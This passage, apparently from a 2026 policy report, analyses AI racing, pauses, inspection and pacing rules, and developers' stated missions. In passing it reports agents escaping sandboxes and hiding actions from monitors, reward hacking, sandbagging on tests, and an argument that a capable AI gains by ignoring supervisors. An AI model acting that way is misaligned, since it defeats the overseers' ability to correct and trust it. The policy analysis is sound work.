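The race argument is strongest if the leader would lose its place as soon as it slowed down. Li Gan, whose model of pauses within one country appeared earlier, examines rivalry between two in *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026). The country behind advances partly through its own research and partly by learning from the leader. If the leader halts, there is less and less left to learn, so the follower slows down as it gets closer. Its catch-up time, as a multiple of the original lead, is

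(1 + u) · ln(1 + u)/u

where u is the ratio of progress from learning to progress from its own research. If u is 4, the multiple is about 2, so a six-month lead gives the leader 12 months. Gan didn't measure this. He took both the six months and the 12 months from the AI Futures Project's judgements and worked out how much the follower must be learning from the leader.

In Gan's scenario, a full-speed race between a leading country and a reckless follower carries an 80% chance of catastrophe. If the leader pauses capability research for 12 months but continues its safety research, the chance falls to 29%. So one country's caution can affect the risk of catastrophe as well as who wins. But the design of the slowdown matters. Capping the monthly risk from the leader's own AI raises the total chance of catastrophe to 97%, because the cap slows the leader only once its systems are already dangerous,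 and lets the follower catch up.

These results assume that the danger from both countries ends when the first one finishes development, perhaps because the winner can stop the loser. If the loser carries on, the chance of catastrophe is 99% with a race and 94% with the 12-month pause. The argument for racing depends on the same assumption, because beating a careless rival removes the danger it poses only if the winner then stops it by persuasion, sabotage or force.

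Whether a winner could do this is uncertain. The United States tested the first nuclear weapon in July 1945 but never turned its monopoly into control over the Soviet Union, which tested its own in August 1949. Superintelligence might give a more lasting advantage, since it could improve itself and work on defences against the rival's AI. But it might be easier to copy than a bomb, because a thief who obtains a model's weights has the finished product. A country that loses control of its superintelligence also gains no power from coming first.

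In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent calls Chinese chip makers "probably many years behind". A lead in chips is not the same as a lead in AI models, but the larger the overall American lead, the weaker the claim that the United States cannot risk slowing down.

### Is space a prize for the winner?

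Some advantages in space already go to whoever arrives first. Under international rules, a satellite operator that files early for a radio frequency and orbit generally has priority over later ones. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bars countries from claiming the Moon or other celestial bodies, but a 2015 American law lets citizens own the materials they extract. The Moon's most useful sites, near polar craters that hold ice, are few, and a country with a working base on one could in practice keep others away.

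None of these prizes requires superintelligence. Winning most of them depends on rockets, licences and money, so a country that developed AI somewhat more slowly would lose little. The main exception is computing in orbit, since SpaceX's plans for it depend on demand for AI.

The first country with self-copying machines could gain a far larger advantage. In Armstrong and Sandberg's plan to turn Mercury into solar collectors, the collecting area grows about 670-fold in five years. A rival that started five years later would have about 1/670 of the leader's collecting area, and most of Mercury might already be used up.

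Other stars would be harder to monopolise. Suppose one country launches probes at 80% of the speed of light, and a century later a second country launches probes at 99%. The later probes arrive first at any star more than about 420 light-years away, and our galaxy is roughly 100,000 light-years across. To keep the galaxy for itself, the first country would have to prevent all later launches.

For people who take the impersonal view, it makes no difference whose descendants settle the galaxies, unless one side would create better lives there than the other. Rivals who want the galaxies for themselves do care who wins, but there are plenty to share. Of the 760 million galaxies in Armstrong and Sandberg's calculation, each side could have 380 million. A guaranteed half is better than an even chance of getting them all if racing also carries a 15% risk that nobody gets any. But an agreement to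 share would be hard to enforce, because a country that had won the race could break its promise.

### What China wants, and what the two governments have agreed

If China is not trying to build superintelligence, American companies are mostly racing one another. Alibaba's roadmap suggests that at least part of Chinese industry is trying. Bessent says Chinese buyers have ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips, the most advanced they can get under licence. He attributes this to their efforts to build their own, though it could also mean they aren't in a hurry. Even if China is holding back now, that would be weak evidence of what it would do if the United States stopped, because a government can change its aims.

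The two governments have begun to talk. Wu (2026) reports in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* that Trump and Xi Jinping, at a summit in Washington in September 2026, agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and to hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits by November. The channel could be useful in a case like the attack by OpenAI's agents. If American agents broke into Chinese power stations, Washington would need a quick way to convince Beijing that nobody had ordered the attack. But VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026), citing Reuters, reports that by mid-November the channel was not yet working and the two sides still relied largely on direct contact between senior officials.

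Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to Bessent, they agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that the agreement doesn't appear in any written statement released after the talks. Neither government has explained how anyone would check compliance. Bessent also expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release.

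None of this limits the pace of development, and competition continued alongside the talks. In the same week, the United States tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. It had also just signed an agreement with nine partners to protect AI supply chains. China's foreign ministry responded that it opposed closed, exclusive groupings. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, says in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* that confidence in the American lead gives Trump more freedom to talk, but that an arms control treaty for AI is "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". As of late November, Trump and Xi expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

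The talks could still help if the race is a problem of trust. Each side needs a reason to think the other might pause, and shared testing methods would give them a common way to judge when a system is dangerous. If the race is a prisoner's dilemma, talks won't be enough, because each side would gain by cheating even if it expected the other to keep the agreement.

### How long could an agreement last?

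Inspections can make cheating unattractive even in a prisoner's dilemma. In Gan's example, each country gets a payoff of 2.5 if both pause and 1.0 if both race. If one secretly advances and the other doesn't respond, the cheater gets 3.2 and the other gets 0.6. If inspectors discover the cheating in time, the other country restarts its own programme and both get 1.0. If the chance of timely discovery is q, the expected payoff from cheating is 1.0q + 3.2(1 − q), which is no more than 2.5 if q is at least 32%.

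Inspectors can therefore deter a government that weighs the odds without catching every cheat. But they would give poor protection against a government that cheated anyway, since it would succeed 68% of the time.

The inspectors' job gets harder as the pause goes on. Gan assumes that both countries keep accumulating chips during the pause, with computing power doubling every six months. The gap between their best models stays the same, but a country that starts cheating later has more chips and can close the gap faster. If the follower started cheating at the beginning of the pause, it would need 12 months to catch up. If it started after one year, it would need 8.6 months, and after two years, 5.7 months.

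A shorter warning time requires more intensive inspections to keep the same chance of discovery. Neither country will pay more for them than the 1.5 it gains from a mutual pause. At the cost Gan assumes, inspections remain affordable as long as the follower needs at least 6.9 months to catch up, so the agreement can last for about 19 months. Some changes to his assumptions make a large difference:

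| Change | Last month in which the agreement can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Inspections cost half as much | 31.8 |
| Inspections cost twice as much | It can't start |
| Both countries do equal safety research during the pause | 25.5 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Follower is six months behind but has equal computing power | It can't start |

The payoffs and costs are illustrative, so the treaty's failure in the nineteenth month is not a forecast for real treaties. The decline in warning time is more reliable, because it follows directly from the growing stock of chips. A treaty that also limited new chips would slow the decline. Without such a limit, each yearly renewal of a pause would leave both sides with less warning than the last, even if both had kept their word.

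Gan's cost of inspections includes only the resources they use. Governments may care more about secrecy, because an inspector who can check a data centre may also learn how to attack it or copy what it contains. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that arms control is rare for this reason.

The threat to restart must also be believable. In Gan's 80% scenario, a race is so dangerous that a country that discovers cheating would do better to keep waiting than to join in, and its rival knows this. No amount of inspection can therefore deter cheating for the first six months, until safety research has made a race more survivable. In this scenario, the agreement can hold only from about month 6 to month 10.

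American chip restrictions have mixed effects on such an agreement. They slow China's research, which lengthens the warning time. But if they also make the United States likely to win a renewed race, China gains less from keeping the agreement and more from cheating. When Gan raises the leader's share of control after a contested race from 50% to 55%, the agreement lasts less than 11 months instead of 19.

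## What lies between racing and pausing?

In Gan's model of a slowdown within one country, a leading AI company uses 50% of its computing power to build stronger models, 5% for safety research and 45% to serve customers. A government could cut the share used to build stronger models and leave the share for customers unchanged, so that people kept the AI they already use while stronger models arrived more slowly. It could instead restrict what companies release but not what they build, or limit the supply of new chips, which would slow everyone down later.

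These choices address different dangers. A ban on releasing stronger models would keep them away from terrorists, but it wouldn't stop a model from escaping its developer. A ban on training them would make an escape less likely, but people could still misuse the models already in circulation.

Somebody also has to order the slowdown, decide when it starts and say what would end it. People use "pause" to describe both a company holding back a finished model for six weeks because it failed a safety test and two governments banning training for twenty years, though these are quite different measures.

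### Protection first

Bostrom argued in *Existential Risks* (2002) that people should slow down dangerous technologies and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the dangerous ones. He called this differential technological development. In the earlier example of a weapon that appears five years before the treaty that controls it, bringing the treaty forward by three years cuts the total risk from 4.9% to 2%. Delaying the weapon by three years would reduce the risk by the same amount, but it might also delay useful discoveries from the same research.

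In *Differential technology development*, Sandbrink, Hobbs, Swett and colleagues (2022) describe several kinds of technology worth developing sooner. Some make a dangerous technology itself safer, as alignment research does for AI. Others protect people from its effects, as vaccines do, or provide a less risky substitute, as solar power can for coal.

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, gave the idea a more accelerationist form in *My techno-optimism* (2023). He calls it d/acc, where the "d" stands for words such as defensive, decentralised and democratic. He wants to speed up work on technologies such as cleaner indoor air and more secure software, because they let people defend themselves without giving a central authority more power. Filtering the air would offer little protection against a misaligned superintelligence, however. In a follow-up essay in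 2025, Buterin considered a "soft pause" that would cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for a year or two at a critical moment.

It can also be hard to tell protective AI research from dangerous AI research. Training a model to follow instructions makes it safer, but it also makes it easier to sell, and the income pays for stronger models. *Radical Optionality* argues more hopefully that some policies would reduce risk without much effect on innovation. This is probably true of building up a government's ability to test models. It's less likely when the danger comes from the stronger model itself, because the only way to avoid that danger for now is to do without the model.

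### Specialised AI

The physicist Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, argues in *Keep the Future Human* (2025) that the greatest danger comes from combining high intelligence, generality and autonomy in one system. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, is far better at its task than any person but can't make plans or do anything else. Aguirre would limit computing power to stop companies from combining all three qualities, and would have them build powerful tools instead.

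On the person-affecting view, the case for speed rests mostly on medical advances, and specialised AI could provide many of them. Suppose superintelligence would prevent two thirds of all deaths, and specialised AI would do the same ten years later. At today's death rate, the delay would lead to about 410 million more deaths, or 5% of the people now alive. Specialised AI would then be the better choice for existing people if superintelligence carried an extra extinction risk of more than about 5%. If the delay were thirty years, the threshold would be about 15%.

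Settling Mars fits less easily within Aguirre's limits. Specialised AI could run greenhouses and design heat shields, but robots preparing a settlement would need considerable autonomy because of the radio delay, and some generality to cope with whatever broke. Engineers might manage with many limited systems and more human supervision. Self-copying probes that dismantle Mercury would need all three qualities, so the limits would rule them out while in force.

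A specialised system that designs harmless viruses for gene therapy might still help somebody design a lethal one, so specialisation does more to prevent loss of control than misuse. Companies have a strong commercial reason to build general systems, since one product can do thousands of jobs. They could also connect a general system to many specialised ones.

### Spending a lead

If a company is six months ahead of its rivals, it can spend five months on safety and still finish first. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom finds this kind of pause relatively attractive, especially once a capable system exists. It needs no new regulator, and it can't last forever because a competitor will catch up. But he says it's unclear who is ahead now, and that any lead is a few months.

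The United States as a whole may have about a year, by the estimate Gan uses, but only if its companies slow down together. Amodei wants companies in democratic countries to agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. He warns that some kinds of coordination would be legally difficult without government support, probably because competition law restricts agreements between rivals. OpenAI's *a blueprint for a federal framework* also favours a role for government, arguing that no single laboratory, company or interest group should decide the pace of AI.

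AI companies could agree to continue development until a model fails a safety test. In *Coordinated pausing*, Alaga and Schuett propose that developers test their models for dangerous abilities. When a model fails, its developer would stop certain kinds of work and tell the others, who would stop similar work too. They would resume once they had studied the danger and added adequate safeguards. If no model fails, the agreement requires almost nothing of developers beyond the tests.

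Under this scheme, a company would also lose less ground by admitting to a dangerous result, because its rivals would have to stop too. A company that had fallen behind might raise a false alarm to halt the others, so somebody independent would have to check the result. The scheme would fail if a model recognised the tests and hid what it could do.

### Four pacing rules

The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026, proposes four rules that the US government could impose on American companies. The group would start with the simplest rule and move on to the more demanding ones. Two of the rules, compute floors and a limit on research models, are alternatives, and the group would use only one of them.

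| Rule | Example | Likely weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary pause | All computing power goes to outside customers | Companies stockpile AI-generated training data beforehand |
| Compute floors | At least 70% goes to customers and 25% to published safety research | Companies use customers' data to train stronger models |
| Limit on research models | Only models at least nine months old may help with AI research | Inspectors have to judge what counts as AI research |
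| Risk cap | Each company may cause at most a 1% existential risk per month | Companies press the assessors for low estimates |

The compute floors require companies to publish their safety research because it is hard to tell apart from other research. A company that used its safety share to make models more powerful would pay the full cost and give the results to its rivals. But companies may keep their best methods out of work they have to publish, which would make the safety research less relevant to their real systems. The AI Futures Project suggests starting with a floor of about 5% and raising it once the arrangement works.

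The limit on research models has the greatest effect when AI is improving fastest. People who doubt that AI will rapidly improve itself can therefore expect to lose little by accepting the limit, since a nine-month-old model would be nearly as good as a new one if they are right. The limit would also delay when an AI system could sabotage the research that shapes its successor.

The group prefers a risk cap to other rules if assessors can enforce it well. Companies could comply in whatever way worked best, such as choosing a safer but less efficient design or switching off a model that misbehaved. But the result would depend on the assessors' judgement, and a government could use a bad assessment to punish a company it disliked.

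The AI Futures Project admits that a 1% cap on monthly risk is enormously high. American aviation rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour. A 1% monthly risk is about one in 73,000 per hour, nearly 14,000 times as high. The potential disaster is also far worse than a plane crash. In the group's example, this kind of regulation lowers the chance of a permanent AI takeover from 75% to about 40% while keeping the United States ahead of China.

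### Can a government limit both danger and delay?

A government might want to promise that the monthly risk will stay below a cap and that no advance in AI will arrive more than 12 months late, since a rival could overtake a country that waited longer. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan works out when a government could keep both promises. His cap is 4.9% a month for three companies together, or about 1.6% each.

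Without protection from safety research, the final model in his scenario is about 57 times too dangerous for the cap. Running it for one month would carry a 94% chance of catastrophe. Safety research therefore has to halve the danger almost six times. If companies put all their computing power into this research, the number of months they need is

ln(57)/(0.236a)

Here 0.236 is Gan's estimate of the protection a month of research provides, and a is the true productivity of safety research as a multiple of that estimate. If the estimate is right, a is 1 and the research takes about 17 months. That leaves enough time, because development takes 18 months at full speed and up to 30 with the permitted delay. But if a is below 0.57, the research takes more than 30 months, and no rule can satisfy both promises.

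Even this is optimistic, because it leaves no computing power for building the model. Gan proposes spending the first 12 months on safety research alone, then following the full-speed path a year late. Computing power doubles every six months in his scenario, so it quadruples during the wait. One eighth of the new supply can then do the work that would have needed half of the original supply, which leaves companies seven eighths for safety. This plan keeps both promises if a is at least 0.69. At exactly 0.69, the chance of catastrophe is 8%, compared with 75% in the main scenario at full speed.

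Under this plan, customers would receive nothing for 30 months. Over five years, they would lose only 13% of the value of AI services, because services in the later years would be much more valuable. The model assumes that companies' computing power keeps doubling, but it's hard to see how they would keep buying chips for so long without customers.

A government with better evidence about safety research could choose a cheaper plan. The table shows the cheapest plan of this type for different values of a.

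| Lowest productivity the government must allow for (a) | Can it keep both promises? | Five-year services lost | Chance of catastrophe at that productivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.57 | No | | |
| Between 0.57 and 0.69 | Unknown | | |
| 0.69 | Yes | 13% | 8% |
| 1 | Yes | 4.1% | 8% |

In the last row, companies do only safety research for seven and a half months. Customers then get 39% of the computing power during development, but still lose about half the value of the first two years' services.

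Gan's paper is a preprint, and he says that its magnitudes are judgements rather than estimates. His figure for the productivity of safety research is especially weak because he works backwards to it from the AI Futures Project's guess that regulation would lower the risk from 75% to 40%. His calculation of what extra time could achieve therefore depends on a guess about the same thing. He also assumes that everything researchers learn from early models helps to protect people from later ones. If half of that knowledge became useless, the plan would fail even at a productivity of 1.

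People who think AI is less dangerous will find the promises easier to keep. If full-speed development carried a 10% risk instead of 75%, the final model would be only about four times too dangerous for the same cap, and the lowest workable productivity under the formula would fall from 0.57 to about 0.21.

The comparison between rules depends less on the exact numbers. If safety research proves half as productive as expected, companies under the risk cap finish 25 months late instead of 12, which might give a rival time to overtake them. Companies under the compute floors finish on the planned date but with more danger. A government that doesn't know how productive safety research is can set either the level of danger or the finish date, but it can't predict the other.

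### What companies and the government tried in 2026

Around the end of July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. It asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the technical and political tools for controlling the pace of automated AI research. People could support having the means to slow down without agreeing on when to use them.

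The first pauses followed the attack by OpenAI's agents. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), for two weeks in August the company stopped some of the training that prepares its models for release, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused its riskier training exercises for several weeks.

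In September, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* proposed three steps. Anthropic committed to the first, which is to give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, so they can check how the company trains its models as well as the finished product. Government supervisors already work inside some banks in this way. The second step is coordination among companies in democratic countries, and the third is an attempt to include authoritarian governments, provided each side can check what the other is doing. Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous ones. He compares studying the 2023 models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

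Later that month, OpenAI paused training of its most capable models after one of them gained limited access to the internet. The pause lasted less than two weeks. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI used it to have teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, and OpenAI fixed them, barred internet access and resumed training on 1 October.

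But OpenAI decided for itself when it was safe to continue. In October, the outside evaluators METR and Redwood Research reported that they had found a way for agents to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored, during a review earlier that year. OpenAI said it had fixed every weakness affecting the safeguards on its working systems, but the evaluators had not verified this. Evaluators embedded in the company could have checked the fixes before training resumed, if OpenAI had agreed to wait.

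On 29 September, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board, according to the Associated Press in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). It is voluntary, and those provisions concern supervision rather than speed. As of December, pacing AI development in the United States still seems to depend mainly on the companies' own promises, and OpenAI's pause had ended two months earlier.

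### Stopping before anyone can see the danger

Most pacing rules depend on somebody noticing the danger in time. Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, doubt that anyone can. Nobody knows how much training would produce a particularly dangerous model, and a limit set too high could be fatal, so they want to stop before AI can automate AI research. The AI Futures Project is confident about aggressive pacing only from roughly when AI fully automates software engineering, although some of its members would start now.

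MIRI's proposed treaty would ban any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and require approval for those above 10²². The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴, so the ban would cover new models trained with as much computation as some already in use. Governments would also have to find the world's AI chips. Anyone with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep their chips in a monitored facility.

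Gan's scenario shows why a late start is dangerous. At full speed, models go through the upper half of their range of ability in the last three months of an 18-month period, and about three quarters of the total danger falls then. A government that spent three months confirming an alarming test result could miss most of its chance to act.

One reply is that pacing can start before an alarm. The AI Futures Project wants assessors to forecast the risk before each period of development, and it recommends trying out moderate limits immediately so that inspectors gain experience. This helps if the forecasts are roughly right, but it doesn't address MIRI's worry that an unexpected jump in ability could make them badly wrong.

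Another reply is that stopping early may prevent researchers from learning how to make AI safe. If Amodei's comparison with bacteria is right, a halt before 2023 would have left them studying models from which they could learn little. MIRI's supporters can answer that today's models are good enough to study, and that the treaty would let people keep them. Amodei says that current models offer an almost endless supply of useful evidence, which makes it harder for him to argue that researchers need stronger ones soon.

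The limit on training would also weaken over time. If better methods halved the computing power needed each year, after ten years a permitted training run could produce a model that would take about 1,000 times as much computing power to train today. Scher and colleagues would therefore restrict research into better methods too. Research is harder to check than a building full of chips, and restricting it requires governments to control what scientists study and publish. Scher and colleagues admit that the treaty would give up useful AI, risk leaking secrets to inspectors and create some openings for authoritarian abuse, though they think the present course carries a greater risk of such abuse.

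Supporters of a risk cap and supporters of a global halt could agree on the first steps, because both policies require inspectors who know what companies are training. The AI Futures Project and MIRI both want better ways to monitor chips, and MIRI also proposes building up to its treaty in stages. A government could start work on inspection and monitoring before deciding whether to slow development or stop it.

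### How a pause can backfire

Bostrom lists fourteen ways in which a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm. If a pause comes too early, people may conclude that it was pointless and refuse another when they need it. If nobody heeds calls for a pause and no disaster follows, later warnings will lose credibility. Hurried regulation may produce paperwork that delays useful products without reducing the real dangers. Development may also move to less careful companies or countries.

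Several of the worst cases involve governments. If a pause exempts national security, AI research may move from companies to the armed forces, with more emphasis on weapons and less public oversight. A small group could then use the technology to seize power. Bostrom thinks an international ban with effective inspections might avoid this, because it could cover military projects. But he fears that the system needed to enforce it could lead towards worldwide tyranny. Compute floors and embedded evaluators need less policing than a global ban, but they wouldn't prevent a secret military project either.

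He also worries that a pause would create a compute overhang, a stock of chips and better methods that allows a sudden leap when the pause ends. With computing power doubling every six months, a two-year pause would leave companies with 16 times as much as they had at the start. People would also have had no chance to get used to the intermediate models.

Gan's results suggest that an overhang isn't always harmful. In his scenario, a 12-month pause at the start lowers the chance of catastrophe by about five percentage points, even if nobody learns anything from it. Companies resume with four times the computing power, so they spend less time with each dangerous model before the final one. A similar pause starting after about month 13 raises the risk. But these figures assume that moving faster doesn't make each step more dangerous, which is probably wrong for AI, so the faster progress after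 a pause could do more harm than the pause prevented.

Governments can also prevent the leap. In Gan's plan, companies resume by putting one eighth of their computing power into capability research, which is no more than they would have had for it a year earlier. The AI Futures Project has proposed a harsher remedy, which it calls mutually assured compute destruction, for an international agreement. Limits on making new chips would stop much of the stock from building up.

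The last danger on Bostrom's list is that a temporary pause becomes permanent. People might always prefer to wait a little longer. The people in charge might also be neither very old nor very sick, so each new group would have its own reasons to delay. An expiry date would help, because supporters would have to win the argument for each renewal. It would be less effective if renewal became routine, and more dangerous if the pause expired before anyone had made AI safe.

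Bostrom gives no probabilities for these outcomes, and racing could cause some of them too. For example, armed forces may take over AI research because a rival seems about to win, and a race may lead to war even without a dispute over a pause. He accepts that even a failed campaign for a pause might bring more money for safety research. He thinks that if the United States and China were level when dangerous systems were about to arrive, they might agree to suspend large training runs for a fixed period, with inspectors checking that their biggest data centres were idle.

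## Does building AI "to serve humanity" settle the question?

The leading AI companies all promise to build AI for the good of humanity. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI commits to ensuring that AGI "benefits all of humanity" and accepts a "primary fiduciary duty" to humanity. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how the company wants its AI model to behave, gives the company's mission as ensuring "that the world safely makes the transition through transformative AI". Musk's AI company, now called SpaceXAI, says in *Understand the Universe* that it is "dedicated to accelerating human scientific discovery". Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, promises "a practical technology explicitly designed only to serve humanity" in *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (2025).

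People draw opposite conclusions about speed from this promise. SpaceX argues in its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) that the rise of AI "intensifies the urgency" of settling other worlds, and it hopes to make AI "a force for human flourishing". Suleyman wants to avoid harm first and accelerate second. He told Albergotti (2025), in *Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge*, that accelerating at all costs would be "a crazy suicide mission". OpenAI's charter supports both positions. In it, OpenAI promises to stop competing if a careful rival comes close to building AGI first, but also says it must be "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities".

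Suleyman rejects "narratives about a race to AGI" in his announcement, but Axios' *Microsoft launches "Humanist Superintelligence" push* (2025) interprets it as a sign that Microsoft wants to catch up in that race. This needn't be hypocrisy, because a developer who thinks rivals are careless can sincerely believe that humanity will be better off if the careful developer finishes first.

### What a stated purpose can do

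A clear purpose can change what engineers build. A company that wants to cure patients may need only a medical system, rather than the very general one it would need to beat people at everything. Suleyman, much like Aguirre, prefers systems that specialise in one field and have limited autonomy. His main example is a Microsoft program that correctly diagnosed 85% of a set of very difficult published cases, compared with about 20% for human doctors. The real gap is probably smaller, because the doctors worked without colleagues, textbooks or search engines. Still, the program didn't need more general abilities, such as running a company or planning a war, to make its diagnoses.

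A purpose can also rule out some uses. OpenAI promises in its charter to avoid enabling uses that "harm humanity or unduly concentrate power". According to Semafor's *Anthropic vows to protect humanity with AI ‘constitution’* (2026), Anthropic requires its model not to "kill or disempower" humanity and trains the model on this rule.

A stated mission also gives the public a standard to enforce. OpenAI began as a charity with a stated mission, so when it restructured in October 2025, the attorneys general of Delaware and California could insist on conditions. Under Delaware's terms, directors making decisions about safety must consider only the mission, not shareholders' profits. The attorneys general would have had much weaker grounds for imposing conditions on a company whose only stated purpose was profit.

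But companies can rewrite their purposes. In its 2016 tax filing, quoted in Fortune (2026), OpenAI described its goal as benefiting humanity "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" and wrote of helping to build "safe AI technology". The programmer Simon Willison points out in *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement* (2026) that by 2024 the statement was down to one sentence, which mentioned neither safety nor money. Alnoor Ebrahim of Tufts University told Fortune that it will be hard to hold OpenAI's boards accountable for safety if their missions don't mention it. Musk founded xAI as a public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh a stated public benefit against profit, but according to Quartz the company had given up that status by May 2024.

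Anthropic is still a public benefit corporation, and a separate trust helps choose its directors. Under Delaware law, though, only shareholders with a large enough stake, not the rest of humanity, can sue the directors for neglecting the public benefit.

### Building a system that does what its makers meant

A developer with good intentions still has to build a machine that acts on them. The computer scientist Stuart Russell compares this problem to the story of King Midas, who asked that everything he touched turn to gold and then couldn't eat. In *Human Compatible* (2019), he argues that a powerful machine with a slightly wrong objective will pursue it at the expense of everything its makers left out.

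Researchers at OpenAI, including Amodei, described a harmless case in 2016. They trained an AI to play a boat-racing game by rewarding it for its score, assuming that a high score meant finishing the race. The AI found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same targets repeatedly. It crashed, caught fire and never finished, but it scored about 20% more than human players.

Russell's remedy is to build machines that are unsure what people want and have to learn it from them. Suppose an AI thinks its plan has a 70% chance of doing 10 units of good and a 30% chance of doing 10 units of harm. If it acts at once, the expected value is 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10, or 4. If it first gives people the chance to stop the plan, and they can always tell whether it is harmful, the expected value is 0.7 × 10, or 7. An uncertain machine therefore has a reason to let people switch it off. Dylan Hadfield-Menell,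 Russell and colleagues made this argument in *The Off-Switch Game* (2017).

The argument weakens as AI becomes better than its supervisors at judging plans. If people judge the plan correctly only 60% of the time, letting them decide is worth 0.7 × 0.6 × 10 − 0.3 × 0.4 × 10, or 3. Acting without asking is worth 4, so the AI would do more good by ignoring them. In this example, people have to be right more than 70% of the time to be worth asking. A superintelligence might often understand a plan's consequences far better than people do.

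Suleyman admits that nobody he has met has "a reassuring answer" to how to guarantee that superintelligence is safe. He adds that people would have to keep it under control for ever, because it would go on improving. If the controls had a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing each year, the chance of at least one failure in a century would be about 10%.

### Keeping the promise under pressure

A developer may also drift from its purpose. In January 2024, OpenAI replaced its ban on using its models for "military and warfare" with narrower rules against using them to harm people or develop weapons. In February 2025, Google dropped its 2018 promise not to build AI for weapons. Both companies could argue, perhaps rightly, that helping democracies defend themselves serves humanity, but then the same purpose was compatible with both adopting these restrictions and relaxing them.

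Commercial pressure can have a similar effect. *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) attributes OpenAI's habit of "buying huge amounts of compute while our revenue is relatively small" to its belief in universal prosperity. A company that has to earn back that money will find it harder to stop when a model looks dangerous. SpaceX's official mission is to make life multiplanetary, but *SpaceX IPO targets $28.5 trillion total addressable market* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that AI accounts for $26.5 trillion, or 93%, of the market the company hopes to sell to, while space accounts for about 1%. These estimates are probably very optimistic, but they indicate where the company expects to make its money.

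The worst failure of this kind would be for a few people to use AI to seize power. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that taking over a country has always required the cooperation of many people. During the August 1991 coup attempt in Moscow, an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within days. Suppose a plot needs twenty commanders, each with a 90% chance of obeying. If they decide independently, the chance that all of them obey is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. Twenty AI systems trained in the same way would probably all make the same decision, so the chance that all of them obey might stay close to 90%.

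Davidson and colleagues describe several ways this could happen. A head of government could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only one person. An employee of an AI company could give its models a secret loyalty, which they might pass on to the models they help build. Or a small group could keep the most capable systems to itself and use them to plan a takeover. Davidson and colleagues recommend that developers train models to refuse to help with coups, let outsiders check them for hidden loyalties, and give several independent bodies access to the strongest systems. Anthropic's constitution includes a rule of the first kind, which forbids the model to help anyone, including Anthropic, seize power illegitimately.

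Altman presents a choice between a few companies controlling superintelligence and ordinary people holding power through wide access to it. The Decoder notes that he omits the possibility of many competing providers, so OpenAI could remain at the centre of a system it calls decentralised. A billion people can each have an AI assistant while one company decides what all the assistants will do. Open weights would avoid this but would also make it easier for a terrorist to use the model.

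Slowing AI development doesn't reliably prevent a seizure of power. It would help if it gave courts and parliaments time to adapt, or kept one group from getting far ahead of everyone else, but it would make things worse if governments were exempt from the slowdown.

### Useful things that add up to harm

Developers can't control everything other people do with a helpful invention. In 2022, Fabio Urbina and colleagues at a small American drug company reported an experiment with an AI model they used to look for new medicines. The model normally avoided toxic molecules. When they changed it to favour them, it generated about 40,000 candidates in less than six hours, including the nerve agent VX. They didn't make any of them, and making such chemicals is much harder than designing them on a computer. But the experiment showed that a model built to help treat disease could be repurposed to design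 chemical weapons.

Harm could also come from millions of uses that are each beneficial. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit, David Duvenaud and colleagues argue that economies and governments serve people partly because companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. In rich countries, about half of tax revenue comes from personal income tax and social security contributions, most of which people pay out of their wages. If AI did nearly all the work, a government could raise its money from a few companies that own data centres, and it would lose much less by ignoring everyone else.

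This can happen without anyone intending it. A hospital that uses AI to read scans saves lives, and a ministry that uses it to process benefits saves money. Any organisation that refused to use AI would fall behind those that did. Kulveit and colleagues compare the result to countries that rely on oil revenue, whose rulers often depend little on their citizens' work and give them little say. They also expect the effects to reinforce one another, because companies with more economic power could influence the laws meant to restrain them.

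One reply is that people could keep their votes and live well on a share of the new wealth. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2018), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, calculate that if the world economy grew to 50 to 75 times its 2017 size, or about six doublings, 5% of it would be enough to pay everyone $40,000 a year. There would probably be enough money, but people without economic or military importance would depend on others' willingness to pay them. Bostrom and colleagues also warn that automated security and surveillance could let a regime survive without public support.

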